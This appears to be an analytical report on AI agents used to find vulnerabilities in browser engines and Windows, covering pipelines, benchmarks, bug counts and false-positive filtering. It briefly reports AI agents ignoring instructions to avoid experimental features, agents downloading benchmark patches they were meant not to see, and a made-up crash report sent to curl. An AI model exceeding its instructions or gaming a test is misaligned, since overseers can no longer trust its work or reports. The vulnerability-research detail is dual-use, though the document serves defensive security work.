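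Many past bugs have similar causes, so agents that start from different seeds often arrive at the same idea. AFuzz keeps a record of every scenario its agents have explored. When the Investigator proposes a new one, AFuzz first looks for earlier scenarios within 20 lines of it in the same file. If it finds any, a small, cheap model compares the hypotheses. If they describe the same mistake, AFuzz drops the new scenario and gives the Investigator a summary of what earlier agents found.

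AFuzz also tries to avoid repetition by choosing dissimilar seeds, because a single fuzzing campaign or audit can produce many bug reports with the same cause. Before the search, the Analyzer summarises every seed, and another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. An algorithm then repeatedly picks the seed that adds the most variety to those already chosen, measured by the determinant of a table of similarities between the seeds. For two seeds with similarity *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*², so near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, while seeds with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96.

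Much of the remaining design came from watching agents fail. The agents tended to read only the latest entries in V8's change history, so Park and Yun shuffled the entries. Some agents kept repeating the same work after their long conversations were condensed to save space, so AFuzz warns agents as their time runs out and stops them after 12 hours. The tool that runs test code also warns an agent when its test depends on switching off a protection that real users have.

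### What AFuzz found in V8 and other engines

Park and Yun collected 3,146 seeds. Between February and April 2026 they ran AFuzz for about a month, which was long enough to process about 750 of the seeds. It found 40 bugs, including three that others had already reported. When Park and Yun published, V8's developers had fixed 28 of the other 37 and confirmed two more, and seven were awaiting review.

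Most of these 40 bugs are not known to be useful to an attacker. Google paid bounties for four of them, $35,000 in total, and two of the four received CVEs. Many of the others are correctness errors, such as a parser that departs from the language's rules. Five affect only processor types, such as RISC-V, that ordinary PCs and phones don't use. Another six appear only when an experimental feature is switched on. The agents were told to leave such features alone but occasionally ignored this instruction. Park and Yun still reported these bugs because Google would have to fix them before releasing the features.

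A few seeds led to many of the bugs AFuzz found. Big Sleep's truncation bug led it to two of the four bugs that earned bounties, worth $16,000 together. Another seed led to three bugs in V8's code for RISC-V and one in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

In their later tests, Park and Yun spent an average of about $8 to $28 per seed, depending on how much reasoning they set the model to do. At those prices, 750 seeds would cost roughly $6,000 to $21,000. The bounties would have covered that, but might not have without the two from Big Sleep's bug.

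To check that fuzzers would miss such bugs, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli, a leading JavaScript fuzzer, on V8 for 72 hours. It covered 17.85% of the code and found no bugs. This is a weak comparison, since Google runs fuzzers on V8 all the time and three more days should turn up little. V8's own fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz's report arrived. A V8 developer still thanked Park and Yun for the report, because the fuzzers' output did not explain the bug.

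Old V8 bugs also helped AFuzz find new bugs in other browsers. Park and Yun ran 100 V8 seeds on SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 100 on JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine. AFuzz found five bugs in SpiderMonkey, one of them a duplicate, and 14 in JavaScriptCore. For example, a V8 bug from 2021 involved a cache that fetched a property from the wrong object, and AFuzz found the same mistake in a different kind of cache in JavaScriptCore. Separate teams develop these engines, but all three implement the same language and use many of the same techniques to run it quickly.

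The method has less information to use where past bugs are secret or poorly described. Microsoft publishes only short CVE entries for Windows, so Park and Yun had to write seeds by hand when they adapted AFuzz to the Windows kernel. AFuzz found several vulnerabilities there, and it also found a heap buffer overflow in ANGLE.

Park and Yun also tried two open-weights models in place of Claude. Google's Gemma 4 often failed to call its tools in the right format and found nothing in 100 seeds. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, called the tools correctly, but its ideas were weaker. It found one bug in 27 seeds and used about 700 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Park and Yun ran both tests in spring 2026 and expect open models to improve.

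### With and without past bugs

To measure how much the seeds helped, Park and Yun removed the Analyzer and the past bugs, then told the Investigator to explore V8's parser, interpreter and compilers on its own. They gave each version a budget of about $1,000 at each of three effort levels, which control how much the model reasons.

| Effort level | Bugs found with past bugs | Bugs found without | Scenarios that were new, with past bugs | Scenarios that were new, without |
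|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 | 98% | 76% |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 99% | 81% |
| Low | 4 | 0 | 92% | 73% |

In total, AFuzz found nine bugs with seeds and two without, spending about $3,000 on each approach. This result is suggestive, since a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in fifteen if seeds made no difference. Without seeds, the agents also kept returning to the same ideas. The evidence for this is stronger, because it comes from many scenarios instead of a handful of bugs and is consistent at every effort level. Agents without seeds also read more before they had an idea. At high effort, a search cost about $500 on average without a seed and $25 with one.

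However, a past bug both shows an agent a particular kind of mistake and gives it a narrow task, and this test can't separate the two effects. Anthropic's and Mozilla's agents get a narrow task without a past bug, because each starts from one file. Park and Yun compared their seeds with a broad survey of V8's main components, so an assigned file might work just as well.

Choosing dissimilar seeds helped less. Park and Yun compared it with taking the newest seeds first and with picking at random, all at medium effort. On 100 seeds, 94% of the scenarios from dissimilar seeds were new, against 91% for random picks and 80% for the newest. The newest seeds cost the most to process, at $22.60 each, against a little over $19 for the other two methods. But random picks led to six bugs, dissimilar seeds to three and the newest to two. With a fixed budget of about $1,000, dissimilar seeds and random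 picks led to two bugs each, and the newest seeds to one.

Park and Yun call the differences in bug counts inconclusive, which seems right. Random picking already avoids most of the clustering, so there was little repetition left to remove. Reducing repetition also may not lead to more bugs being found, since the ideas that repeat may be the good ones.

### One agent or four?

Park and Yun also tested whether AFuzz needs four agents. They tried a three-agent version, in which one agent both looked for suspicious code and tested it, and a version in which a single agent did everything. Both had the same detailed instructions as the four-agent version, except for the descriptions of the stages, but neither had the record of explored scenarios. The results below are for high effort.

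| Design | Past bugs run | Total cost | Real bugs | False positives | Cost per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 100 | $2,846 | 9 | 1 | $316 |
| Three agents | 100 | $1,583 | 3 | 2 | $528 |
| One agent | 100 | $1,189 | 8 | 1 | $149 |
| Four agents | 39 | $986 | 3 | 1 | $329 |
| Three agents | 62 | $994 | 3 | 2 | $331 |
| One agent | 82 | $994 | 8 | 0 | $124 |

On the same 100 seeds, four agents found one more bug than a single agent and cost $1,657 more. When each setup had about $1,000 to spend, the single agent got through twice as many seeds and found eight bugs, while the four agents found three. Park and Yun conclude that four agents make sense for a team short of seeds, and one agent for a team short of money.

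The first half of that advice has little support. A difference of one bug in a hundred seeds could easily be luck. Even the split of eight to three is weak evidence, since two equally good designs would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. Three agents also did much worse than both one and four for no obvious reason, so chance probably played a large part. Four agents cost about 2.4 times as much per seed, and that difference is much more certain because all 100 seeds contribute to it.

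To get a larger sample, Park and Yun took 21 bugs found in these tests and ran each one's seed five more times with every design, for 105 reruns per design at each effort level. At high effort, four agents found the known bug again in 32 reruns, one agent in 25 and three agents in 15. At medium effort, four agents found it in 19, one agent in 17 and three agents in 19. Four agents may therefore have a slight advantage per attempt when the model reasons at length, but one attempt by four agents costs as much as two by a single agent.

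The effort level had a bigger effect than the number of agents. Across the three designs, the agents rediscovered the bug in 72 of 315 reruns at high effort, 55 at medium and 27 at low. This comparison may slightly favour high effort, because high-effort runs originally found many of the 21 bugs.

One clean pass is weak evidence that no bugs remain. In the reruns, even the best design missed the bug in 73 of 105 attempts, although each bug was known to be findable from the seed used. It never found six of the 21 bugs again in five tries. Google's practice of making repeated passes over the same code therefore makes sense.

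Separate roles didn't reduce false positives either. Across the three effort levels on 100 seeds, the four-agent design reported 16 real bugs and four false positives. The one-agent design, which had no separate Validator, reported 12 real bugs and two false positives.

A single agent did so well partly because it often started helper agents and kept a to-do list, both of which Claude Code allows. It divided up the work as it went along instead of following stages that Park and Yun had fixed in advance. They point to a similar finding that single agents outperformed teams using the same number of tokens on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

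Park and Yun divided the work by step, whereas Microsoft's MDASH also has specialists for different kinds of bug. Taesoo Kim, who leads this research at Microsoft, says in the company's *From research to reality* that a model with one long list of things to look for gets distracted and may find none of them. He says a model told to look for a single kind of bug works faster and searches more deeply. Kim's team studies past vulnerabilities that the system would have missed and creates a new specialist for each gap.

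But MDASH also has an always-active general model that catches more than half of all the bugs. Kim describes these as relatively shallow and says the specialists find bugs that the system would otherwise miss. Microsoft doesn't break the results down by severity or compare the specialists with a general model given their share of the budget. The KAIST experiments don't settle the matter, because even AFuzz's single agent was a specialist in the sense that it had a single past bug to work from.

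Kim also says that language models are poor at finding bugs that depend on a formal specification, because they have to compare its exact wording with loosely structured code. However, AFuzz found several mostly minor violations of the JavaScript specification in V8, which suggests that models can find some of these bugs.

### Agents combined with fuzzers

AFuzz's agents work without a fuzzer, but fuzzing is central to *FuzzingBrain V2*. The system divides a project by feature, such as reading one section of an image file, and its agents examine the code one function at a time. Its developers found that a model given several functions at once concentrates on some and overlooks others. The agents describe each suspicious point by its place in the program's logic, because models often make up line numbers. Another agent checks each point, and then an agent and the fuzzers try to produce an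 input that triggers the bug.

*FuzzingBrain V2* counts something as a vulnerability only if an input reliably makes a sanitizer report an error. This requirement provides strong evidence for each find but excludes logic bugs, including the many bugs AFuzz found that make V8 produce wrong results.

The system detected 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark from the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. This 90% score is high, but it covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the agents added to the fuzzers, or the fuzzers to the agents. The benchmark consists of C and C++ projects already set up for fuzzing, which favours this design. The paper reports 29 newly discovered bugs in the abstract but 41 in the introduction, so the benchmark is the better guide to what the system can do.

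Kim's earlier team won the same contest, and several of its members helped build MDASH at Microsoft. MDASH is the best evidence that a pipeline can improve without better models. It first scored 88.45% on the CyberGym benchmark. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that a rebuilt version scored 96.5% with the same models, reducing failures from about 174 to 52.

Most of the gain came from the first stages of the pipeline, where MDASH prepares the code and scans it for possible bugs. The new version separates the code it is examining more clearly from the surrounding code and maps more of the places where outside data enters. It also maps more accurately which functions call which, and it no longer activates specialists that are clearly irrelevant to the project.

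Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 failures. With newer OpenAI models finding the bugs, MDASH solved 19 when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the test cases, 21 when GPT-5.5 wrote them, and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber did. The newer models mainly helped by describing bugs more exactly. In one task, the older models had warned only that some cleanup code might release memory too early, and the agents that check findings rejected the report. GPT-5.5 identified the exact path through the code. Microsoft didn't rerun the tasks MDASH had already solved, so its projected score of about 98% assumes the newer models would solve them all.

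Of the 52 failures, 34 occurred at the last step, where MDASH had found the bug and accepted it but couldn't build a working test case. Many of these tasks needed a complicated file, such as a font or a video, that the program would accept as valid. Browsers handle these formats, so they would probably present the same difficulty.

Single models score lower on CyberGym than MDASH, which reached 96.5% with an older set of models. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. The gap may overstate the pipeline's advantage, because Microsoft counted any crash as a success, even from a different bug than the one described. CyberGym normally requires the test case to crash the vulnerable version and not the patched one. The systems may also have spent very different amounts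 per task.

Microsoft's engineers also used CyberGym to guide their improvements, so some of the gain may not carry over to other code. For instance, they taught MDASH to recognise existing fuzz targets as places where data enters a program. This helps a lot in CyberGym, where the tasks come from fuzzing projects, but less in parts of Chrome that have no fuzz targets. Microsoft says that real searches involve more ambiguity than any fixed benchmark.

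### Testing agents on browser engines

CyberGym consists mostly of smaller projects, but a newer benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes browser engines. It contains 344 past vulnerabilities: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent was given the vulnerable source code, the files to examine, the type of bug and the type of error to expect. It had 90 minutes to write a test case that triggered the bug, and it was not allowed to use a fuzzer.

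| Model and harness | Solved in V8 | Solved in SpiderMonkey | Solved in Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 48% | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 35% | 25% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 in OpenCode | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The browser engines were harder than Linux for the stronger models. Programs use the Linux kernel through a fixed set of calls, so the agent mainly has to work out which calls to make and in what order. In a JavaScript engine, the agent has to write a script that indirectly brings the compiler and the memory manager into the right state.

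Claude's low scores are largely due to the time limit. It ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks, but solved 61% of those it finished. Lee and colleagues still count the unfinished tasks as failures, since every model had the same 90 minutes. Across all three projects, Claude cost about $72 per solved task, compared with $19 for GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from this work in their set-up.

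The three open-weights models at the bottom of the table were cheap per attempt but expensive per success. GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each V8 bug it solved. Open models usually stopped well before the time limit, often without making the program crash. Park and Yun saw the same pattern in AFuzz.

A crash alone is poor evidence of success. Claude crashed V8 in 42 tasks but triggered the bug that the task was about in only 23 of them. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every test case on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, then had a language model judge which bug had caused the crash. Their manual checks found no mistakes by this judge on the browser tasks. Unintended crashes also led the project to two unknown bugs in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty, and to a bug in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported.

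In SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Claude solved 29. They had only 20 in common, so together they solved 55. This may support using several models in a pipeline, as Google and Microsoft do, but two runs of GPT-5.5 might also have solved different tasks, since AFuzz often failed to find the same bug twice with the same model. In V8, adding Claude's results to GPT-5.5's raised the total only from 49 to 51.

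Scores on SEC-bench Pro have since risen. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 71.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reported 85.4% for that model and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the benchmark as a test on JavaScript engines, so these scores probably leave out Linux. GPT-5.5's 45.8% is close to the 45.9% that Lee and colleagues' figures give for V8 and SpiderMonkey combined.

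Even so, scores from different announcements are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose eight points between July and September under the same model name. In the June announcement that Neowin covered, GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%. The announcements may have used different settings, time limits or sets of tasks.

The tasks are also old bugs with public fixes, and a model may have seen some of them in training. In earlier Linux runs with internet access, Lee and colleagues found agents downloading the patches that the benchmark was meant to hide, so they repeated the Linux tests for Codex offline.

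OpenAI's July results directly compare one agent with several. In GPT-5.6 Sol's "ultra" setting, four agents work in parallel by default. This setting scored 74.3%, three points more than a single agent. OpenAI says the four agents use more tokens but finish sooner. A team with a deadline may value the speed more than the three points.

### The model and the pipeline

Changing the model has had a larger effect than adding agents wherever someone has measured both on browser code. In OpenAI's July results, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol added 25 points, and going from one agent to four added three. When Lee and colleagues switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in the same Codex harness, the number of browser tasks solved rose from 62 to 95 out of 207. Park and Yun did not reliably find more bugs when they divided the work among four agents.

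These tests leave out much of what a pipeline does. SEC-bench Pro identifies the files that contain the bug and the type of bug for the agent. A real search has to find the right files first, and a past bug, a file rating or a threat model could help most at that stage. AFuzz's results with and without seeds support this, as does MDASH's improvement, which came mostly from better preparation and scanning. The evidence is therefore considerably better for pipelines that direct agents to the right place than for those that split one investigation among several roles.

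Some kind of harness is also essential. In Google's 2024 Naptime tests, tools for reading and running code made a far greater difference than anything in these newer comparisons. Even the simplest designs now have such tools. AFuzz's single agent could search the code, run tests and call on helpers, so Park and Yun compared a good harness with a more elaborate one. They warn that their design rests on observations of current models and might not suit the next generation. Some older techniques, such as putting worked examples in the instructions, have already become less useful as models have improved.

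Mozilla credits both the models and the pipeline for the sudden improvement in its results. It has seen each new model get better at finding possible bugs, writing test cases and explaining the bugs' causes and consequences. But Mozilla did not run a controlled test, and its engineers kept improving the harness while they changed models, so the two effects can't be separated. The central instruction to each agent has stayed simple. Most of the later engineering went into running the search at scale and handling its output, because a better model also produces more reports for developers to check.

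## How are false findings filtered out, and how many get through?

Language models can suggest possible vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply than engineers can check them. Mozilla ran into this problem in its early audits of Firefox, when it had models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk parts of the code. The models reported possible vulnerabilities without running anything. Mozilla saw some promise in the results, but too many were wrong for it to extend the audits to more of the browser.

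Reading code without testing it is misleading because what makes the code safe is often elsewhere. A function may lack a check that all its callers already make, or an apparent bug may require a state that the browser never enters. For example, a model that only read Firefox's code might well have reported some of the sandbox escapes that Mozilla's later agents tried without success.

### Running the code to test a claim

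An agent that suspects a memory error now writes a small test case and runs it in a version of the program built with a sanitizer. If the program misuses memory, the sanitizer reports the kind of error and where in the code it happened, and the agent can include that output and the test case in its report. If the sanitizer finds no error, the agent revises the idea or drops it. Mozilla considers this the key feature of a good harness, because it lets agents find real bugs and dismiss speculation that they can't reproduce. Mozilla's own agents start by assuming that their target contains a bug, which would encourage them to invent one if they had no way to test for it.

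Google's Naptime had an automatic crash check in 2024, but models have since become much better at building the input that causes the crash. Anthropic calls this sort of check a "task verifier" and finds that it helps agents search for bugs as well as filter out false findings. The agent gets a reliable answer after each attempt, so it can keep correcting an idea that is nearly right.

A test case also lets developers check a report without trusting the model that wrote it. Firefox's engineers told Anthropic that its reports were credible because they included minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the bugs and proposed patches. A written description of a crash is much weaker evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows a report sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in which the faulty function, the debugger session and the crash were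 all made up.

According to Carlini and colleagues, AddressSanitizer separates real memory bugs from imagined ones perfectly, and their several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg had produced no false positives. This is believable for memory errors, because the sanitizer records what happened in the program and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But its output shows only that the program misused memory in one run, not whether an attacker could cause the same error on a user's computer or how much harm would follow.

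In Chrome's pipeline, the agents that search for bugs may only read the code, not run it, so testing comes later. Google's automated system first discards spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a security problem in Chrome. It then looks for a test case and runs it on the operating system and browser versions that the bug affects. Until that test, the main check on false findings is another agent's opinion.

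### Second opinions from agents and people

In Google's harness, a "critic" agent reviews the first agent's findings using developers' notes on which parts of Chrome trust which. The critic has a separate context, so it works from its own material rather than the conversation that led the first agent to its conclusion. This should make it less likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes. Google says the harness produces fewer false positives, but it gives no rate and doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from the critic.

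Anthropic's harness also ends with a review step, in which Carlini and colleagues give each finished report to a fresh Mythos Preview agent and ask it whether the bug is real and interesting. The sanitizer has already filtered out most false reports of memory bugs, so this agent mainly removes real bugs that hardly matter, such as a minor fault that affects one user in a million under obscure conditions. The reviewer is the same model as the finder, so it may make the same mistake about a piece of code.

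Microsoft tries to avoid this by using a second top model as an independent check in MDASH, its system for searching Windows for vulnerabilities. For each finding, debater agents argue both sides of whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and exploit the bug. If one agent suspects a bug and a debater can't refute it, Microsoft treats the finding as more credible. How much more credible it is should depend on how often debaters refute false findings, which Microsoft doesn't report.

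The share of remaining findings that are real also depends on how many were real to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debate stage keeps 95% of real bugs and 5% of false ones. If 500 of 1,000 findings are real, it keeps 475 real bugs and 25 false ones, so 95% of the remaining findings are real. If only 20 of the 1,000 are real, it keeps 19 real bugs and 49 false ones, so only 28% are real. Browser makers have tested much of their code for years, so many of the easy bugs are gone. A stage that works well on neglected code could therefore perform badly on browser code.

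MDASH next merges findings that describe the same bug, then tries to prove the ones that remain. Agents build an input that should trigger the bug and run it, using AddressSanitizer for C and C++ code. For CLFS, a Windows component that manages log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote a plugin that builds a suitable log file. They say many CLFS findings look interesting until someone tries to build such a file.

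It is unclear how much a second agent's opinion helps once the agent looking for vulnerabilities can run tests. AFuzz had few false positives, but they gave no sign that its separate validating agent helped.

People make the last check in some pipelines. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to validate its reports on other organisations' software before it sends them out. The contractors, or sometimes Anthropic's own staff, reproduce each bug and reassess its severity, then check whether a fix already exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, reports that some maintainers asked to receive findings without this check. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,129 unvetted bugs to maintainers, 175 of which the model had rated high or critical.

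### A real bug, a security bug and a serious bug

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Anthropic's first search of Firefox, which used Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports were true positives.

People had checked only a few of these reports before Anthropic sent them. For the first bug, one researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues confirmed it. After Anthropic shared a few more validated bugs, Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security. The perfect score is therefore good evidence for checking findings by running test cases. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because a test case that crashes a browser almost always reveals a bug of some kind.

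Most of the 112 bugs were not vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* lists 22 security-sensitive bugs, each with its own CVE, and 90 others. Some of the less severe ones were assertion failures, in which the program stops because a condition its programmers assumed to be true is false. Fuzzers often find problems like these, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

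Anthropic has since published figures for a much larger search, in which Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms assessed most of the findings in this sample.

| | Firefox, early 2026 | Open-source projects, to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Findings checked | 112 | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model |
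| Real | 112 (100%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Relevant to security | 22 (20%) | Not given separately |
| High or critical severity | 14 (12.5%) | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Mozilla asked for every crash, whereas the reviewers of the open-source findings saw only the ones the model already considered serious. The lower share of serious bugs in Firefox therefore doesn't mean that the older model was worse at judging severity.

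The second column includes false positives, although Carlini and colleagues had found none in FFmpeg. One likely reason is that the larger search also covered bugs that no sanitizer can confirm. Anthropic's main example is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't break down the 165 wrong findings by type.

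Judging severity seems harder than finding a real bug. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%.

In the larger sample, the model had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, but the reviewers agreed that only 62.4% were. Of the real bugs, 31% were less serious than the model had rated them, so the model's and reviewers' severity ratings matched exactly for at most 69%, well below the 89% in the earlier review.

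The two samples differ in ways that could explain the gap. The 198 reports came from an earlier stage of the work, and Anthropic was sending its most severe bugs to human reviewers first. The model's rating may also have influenced the experts if they saw it before giving their own. Neither sample is specific to browsers. The larger sample is the better guide to how often a "high" rating holds up, because it has nearly nine times as many findings and its result is less likely to be due to chance.

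The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, also receives such reports. Its *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) says that a report from a language model now probably contains a real bug, but that mistakes about severity or exploitability are still common. Stenberg, another recipient, says that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context."

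Figures from browser makers' later searches are harder to interpret. Mozilla has published the number and severity of the bugs it fixed with Mythos Preview, but these figures don't show how many reports engineers rejected. Neither does the count of 81 high-severity Firefox bugs that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla rated these bugs itself, which is good evidence that they are serious, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of reports that failed. The lack of a rate matters less for Mozilla's own work than for an outsider's, because Mozilla has to deal with its own false positives and so has good reason to keep them down.

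### Where the checks are weakest

Logic bugs are the hardest to confirm, because sanitizers don't detect them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly perfect way of validating findings doesn't work for these bugs. They say Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it can identify that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if the code contains a way to bypass the check. But they give no error rate for logic bugs.

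Some logic bugs have an effect that a test can detect, such as a web page reading a file that should be off limits, but others produce nothing definite to observe. In one Firefox bug, a compromised web-page process could pass an image to the parent process. This would help an attacker only if the image decoder also had a vulnerability, and the report Mozilla published didn't identify one. Mozilla still fixed the bug, but a reviewer who required a working demonstration of harm would have rejected the report.

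For such bugs, filtering depends entirely on the critics, debaters and human reviewers, whose error rates are much less well known than those of sanitizers. A false positive rate measured on memory errors therefore shouldn't be applied to a search for logic bugs, which include some of the sandbox escapes that browser makers most want to find.

A second weakness is that an agent may misjudge what an attacker controls. A sanitizer reports an error whether or not a real attacker could create the conditions in the test. This is a particular problem for sandbox escapes, where Mozilla lets its agents change the code that runs in the sandboxed process. If a change also affected the parent process, the agent could create the bug it then reported.

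Other tests have to imitate something outside the browser. For one Firefox bug in the code that looks up web addresses, the agent's test imitated a malicious server. For a bug in the colour picker, it imitated a choice that only a human user could make. Both are reasonable, since an attacker can run a server and a user can choose a colour. But somebody has to judge whether each test is realistic, because a crash doesn't show that. Google's notes on trust boundaries are meant to supply the knowledge needed for this judgement.

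Some bugs, such as those AFuzz found in V8's experimental features, appear only in settings that users don't have. Many assertions exist only in test versions of a browser, so a failed assertion may point to a serious error or to a situation that the released program handles safely. Similarly, one of the critical Windows bugs that Microsoft found affects only machines configured to accept certain secure network connections, such as those of a company VPN.

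Running the test on an ordinary release of the browser, as Anthropic did with its first Firefox bug, removes many of these mistakes. Google's automated tests on the affected versions of Chrome should too. These tests can't remove all of them, because a test machine may still have unusual settings.

Sanitizers can also make a bug look less serious than it is. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux bug that a fuzzer found in 2024. The kernel's memory checker labelled it an out-of-bounds read because that was the first illegal operation. The code then wrote to the wrong place, which is usually more dangerous, and Mythos Preview later exploited the bug. In another case, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system looked unexploitable from the source code because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Only an attempt to build an exploit showed that the protection was missing in that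 part of the code.

Anthropic concludes that building exploits is a useful way to judge severity. Mozilla generally doesn't build them, partly because a failed attempt could lead engineers to dismiss a dangerous bug, and partly because it would rather spend the effort finding and fixing more bugs. Mozilla's policy makes sense for a browser maker that intends to fix the bug anyway. Although a working exploit proves that a bug is serious, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it's harmless, especially as models improve. The drawback is that some of the bugs Mozilla rates sec-high are probably of no use to an attacker.

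Existing severity ratings can also be too low. According to OpenAI figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously reported.

### How many real bugs do the agents miss?

People eventually discover a false positive when they try to fix the bug, but a missed bug may stay hidden for years. Nobody has a full list of Firefox's or Chrome's vulnerabilities, so teams can only test their agents on bugs they already know about.

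Microsoft has published three such tests of MDASH. The first used StorageDrive, a sample device driver from Microsoft's job interviews for security researchers. Microsoft had planted 21 vulnerabilities in it and had never published the code, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives. The other two tests used old, unpatched versions of real Windows components, containing bugs that Microsoft's security response team had confirmed over five years. MDASH found 27 of the 28 bugs in CLFS and all seven in the code that handles internet traffic.

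These results are impressive but probably too optimistic for unknown bugs. Seven bugs is a very small sample, and a system that missed a third of all such bugs would still find all seven about one time in 17. The plugin that builds log files contributed to the CLFS result, and few components have such a plugin. If the test bugs were among the past vulnerabilities that Microsoft studied when it designed MDASH's specialised agents, the agents also had an advantage that they won't have with new bugs.

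The old bugs are also ones that somebody had already found, and the bugs that everybody missed may be harder to find. Microsoft cautions that the results don't predict how many of the next bugs in CLFS the system will catch. False positives are also easier to avoid in a small driver with 21 planted bugs, because so many of the suspicious places really are faulty.

There is less evidence for browsers. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how many old Firefox CVEs Opus 4.6 found again. AFuzz's reruns were less encouraging than Microsoft's tests, because even the best design usually missed bugs that were known to be findable.

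Filters discard some real bugs. Requiring a working test case removes false positives, but also any real bug that the agent can't trigger. This accounted for most of the CyberGym tasks that Microsoft's rebuilt MDASH failed. In Microsoft's first CyberGym run, some otherwise sound test cases failed because the agent had prepared them for the wrong fuzzing tool.

Review agents can also discard real bugs, as MDASH's did when they rejected a correct but vaguely worded warning in another CyberGym task.

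## How many browser vulnerabilities have been found this way?

Agents have found several hundred security bugs in Firefox since February 2026. The totals for Chrome are larger, but they cover bugs from every source, and Google doesn't say how many its agents found. Apple credits an AI tool for some of the bugs in its lists of Safari fixes. Microsoft's results from MDASH are for Windows components, not for its browser, Edge. The numbers are hard to compare because each company counts differently, and Mozilla changed its method during the year.

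### Firefox in February and April

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. According to Anthropic, that is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025.

Mozilla's own pipeline found many more bugs two months later. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that the pipeline had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them sec-high, 80 sec-moderate and 11 sec-low.

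That is about 13 times as many serious bugs as in February, but the newer model probably explains only part of the increase. By April Mozilla had its own harness, ran it on many machines and had repeatedly adjusted the pipeline around it. Mozilla doesn't say how long the search for the 271 bugs took, so the two results can't be compared by bugs found per week.

### Why one month has several totals

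Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. It usually fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and it fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Mozilla says it found 111 of the 423 internally, in addition to the 271, and that these 111 split roughly into thirds, so the three figures of 37 below are approximate.

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 | Found by Mozilla's agents? |
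|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | Yes |
| The same pipeline and model, fixed in other releases | about 37 | Yes |
| The same pipeline with other models | about 37 | Yes |
| Fuzzing and other techniques at Mozilla | about 37 | No |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 | No, but some outsiders use agents too |
| Total | 423 | about 345 (82%) |

If every outside report had also come from an agent, the share would be 91%. The real share is probably between the two figures, since Mozilla received markedly more outside reports in the same months.

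CVE counts don't show how many bugs were found, because Mozilla at the time grouped the bugs its own staff had found into a few shared CVEs. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is 45 more than the 271 because Mozilla's staff also find bugs by fuzzing, by reading code and by running the pipeline with other models. Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities in February each had their own CVE. The February search therefore had about seven times as many CVEs as the April one, although it found less than a tenth as many bugs.

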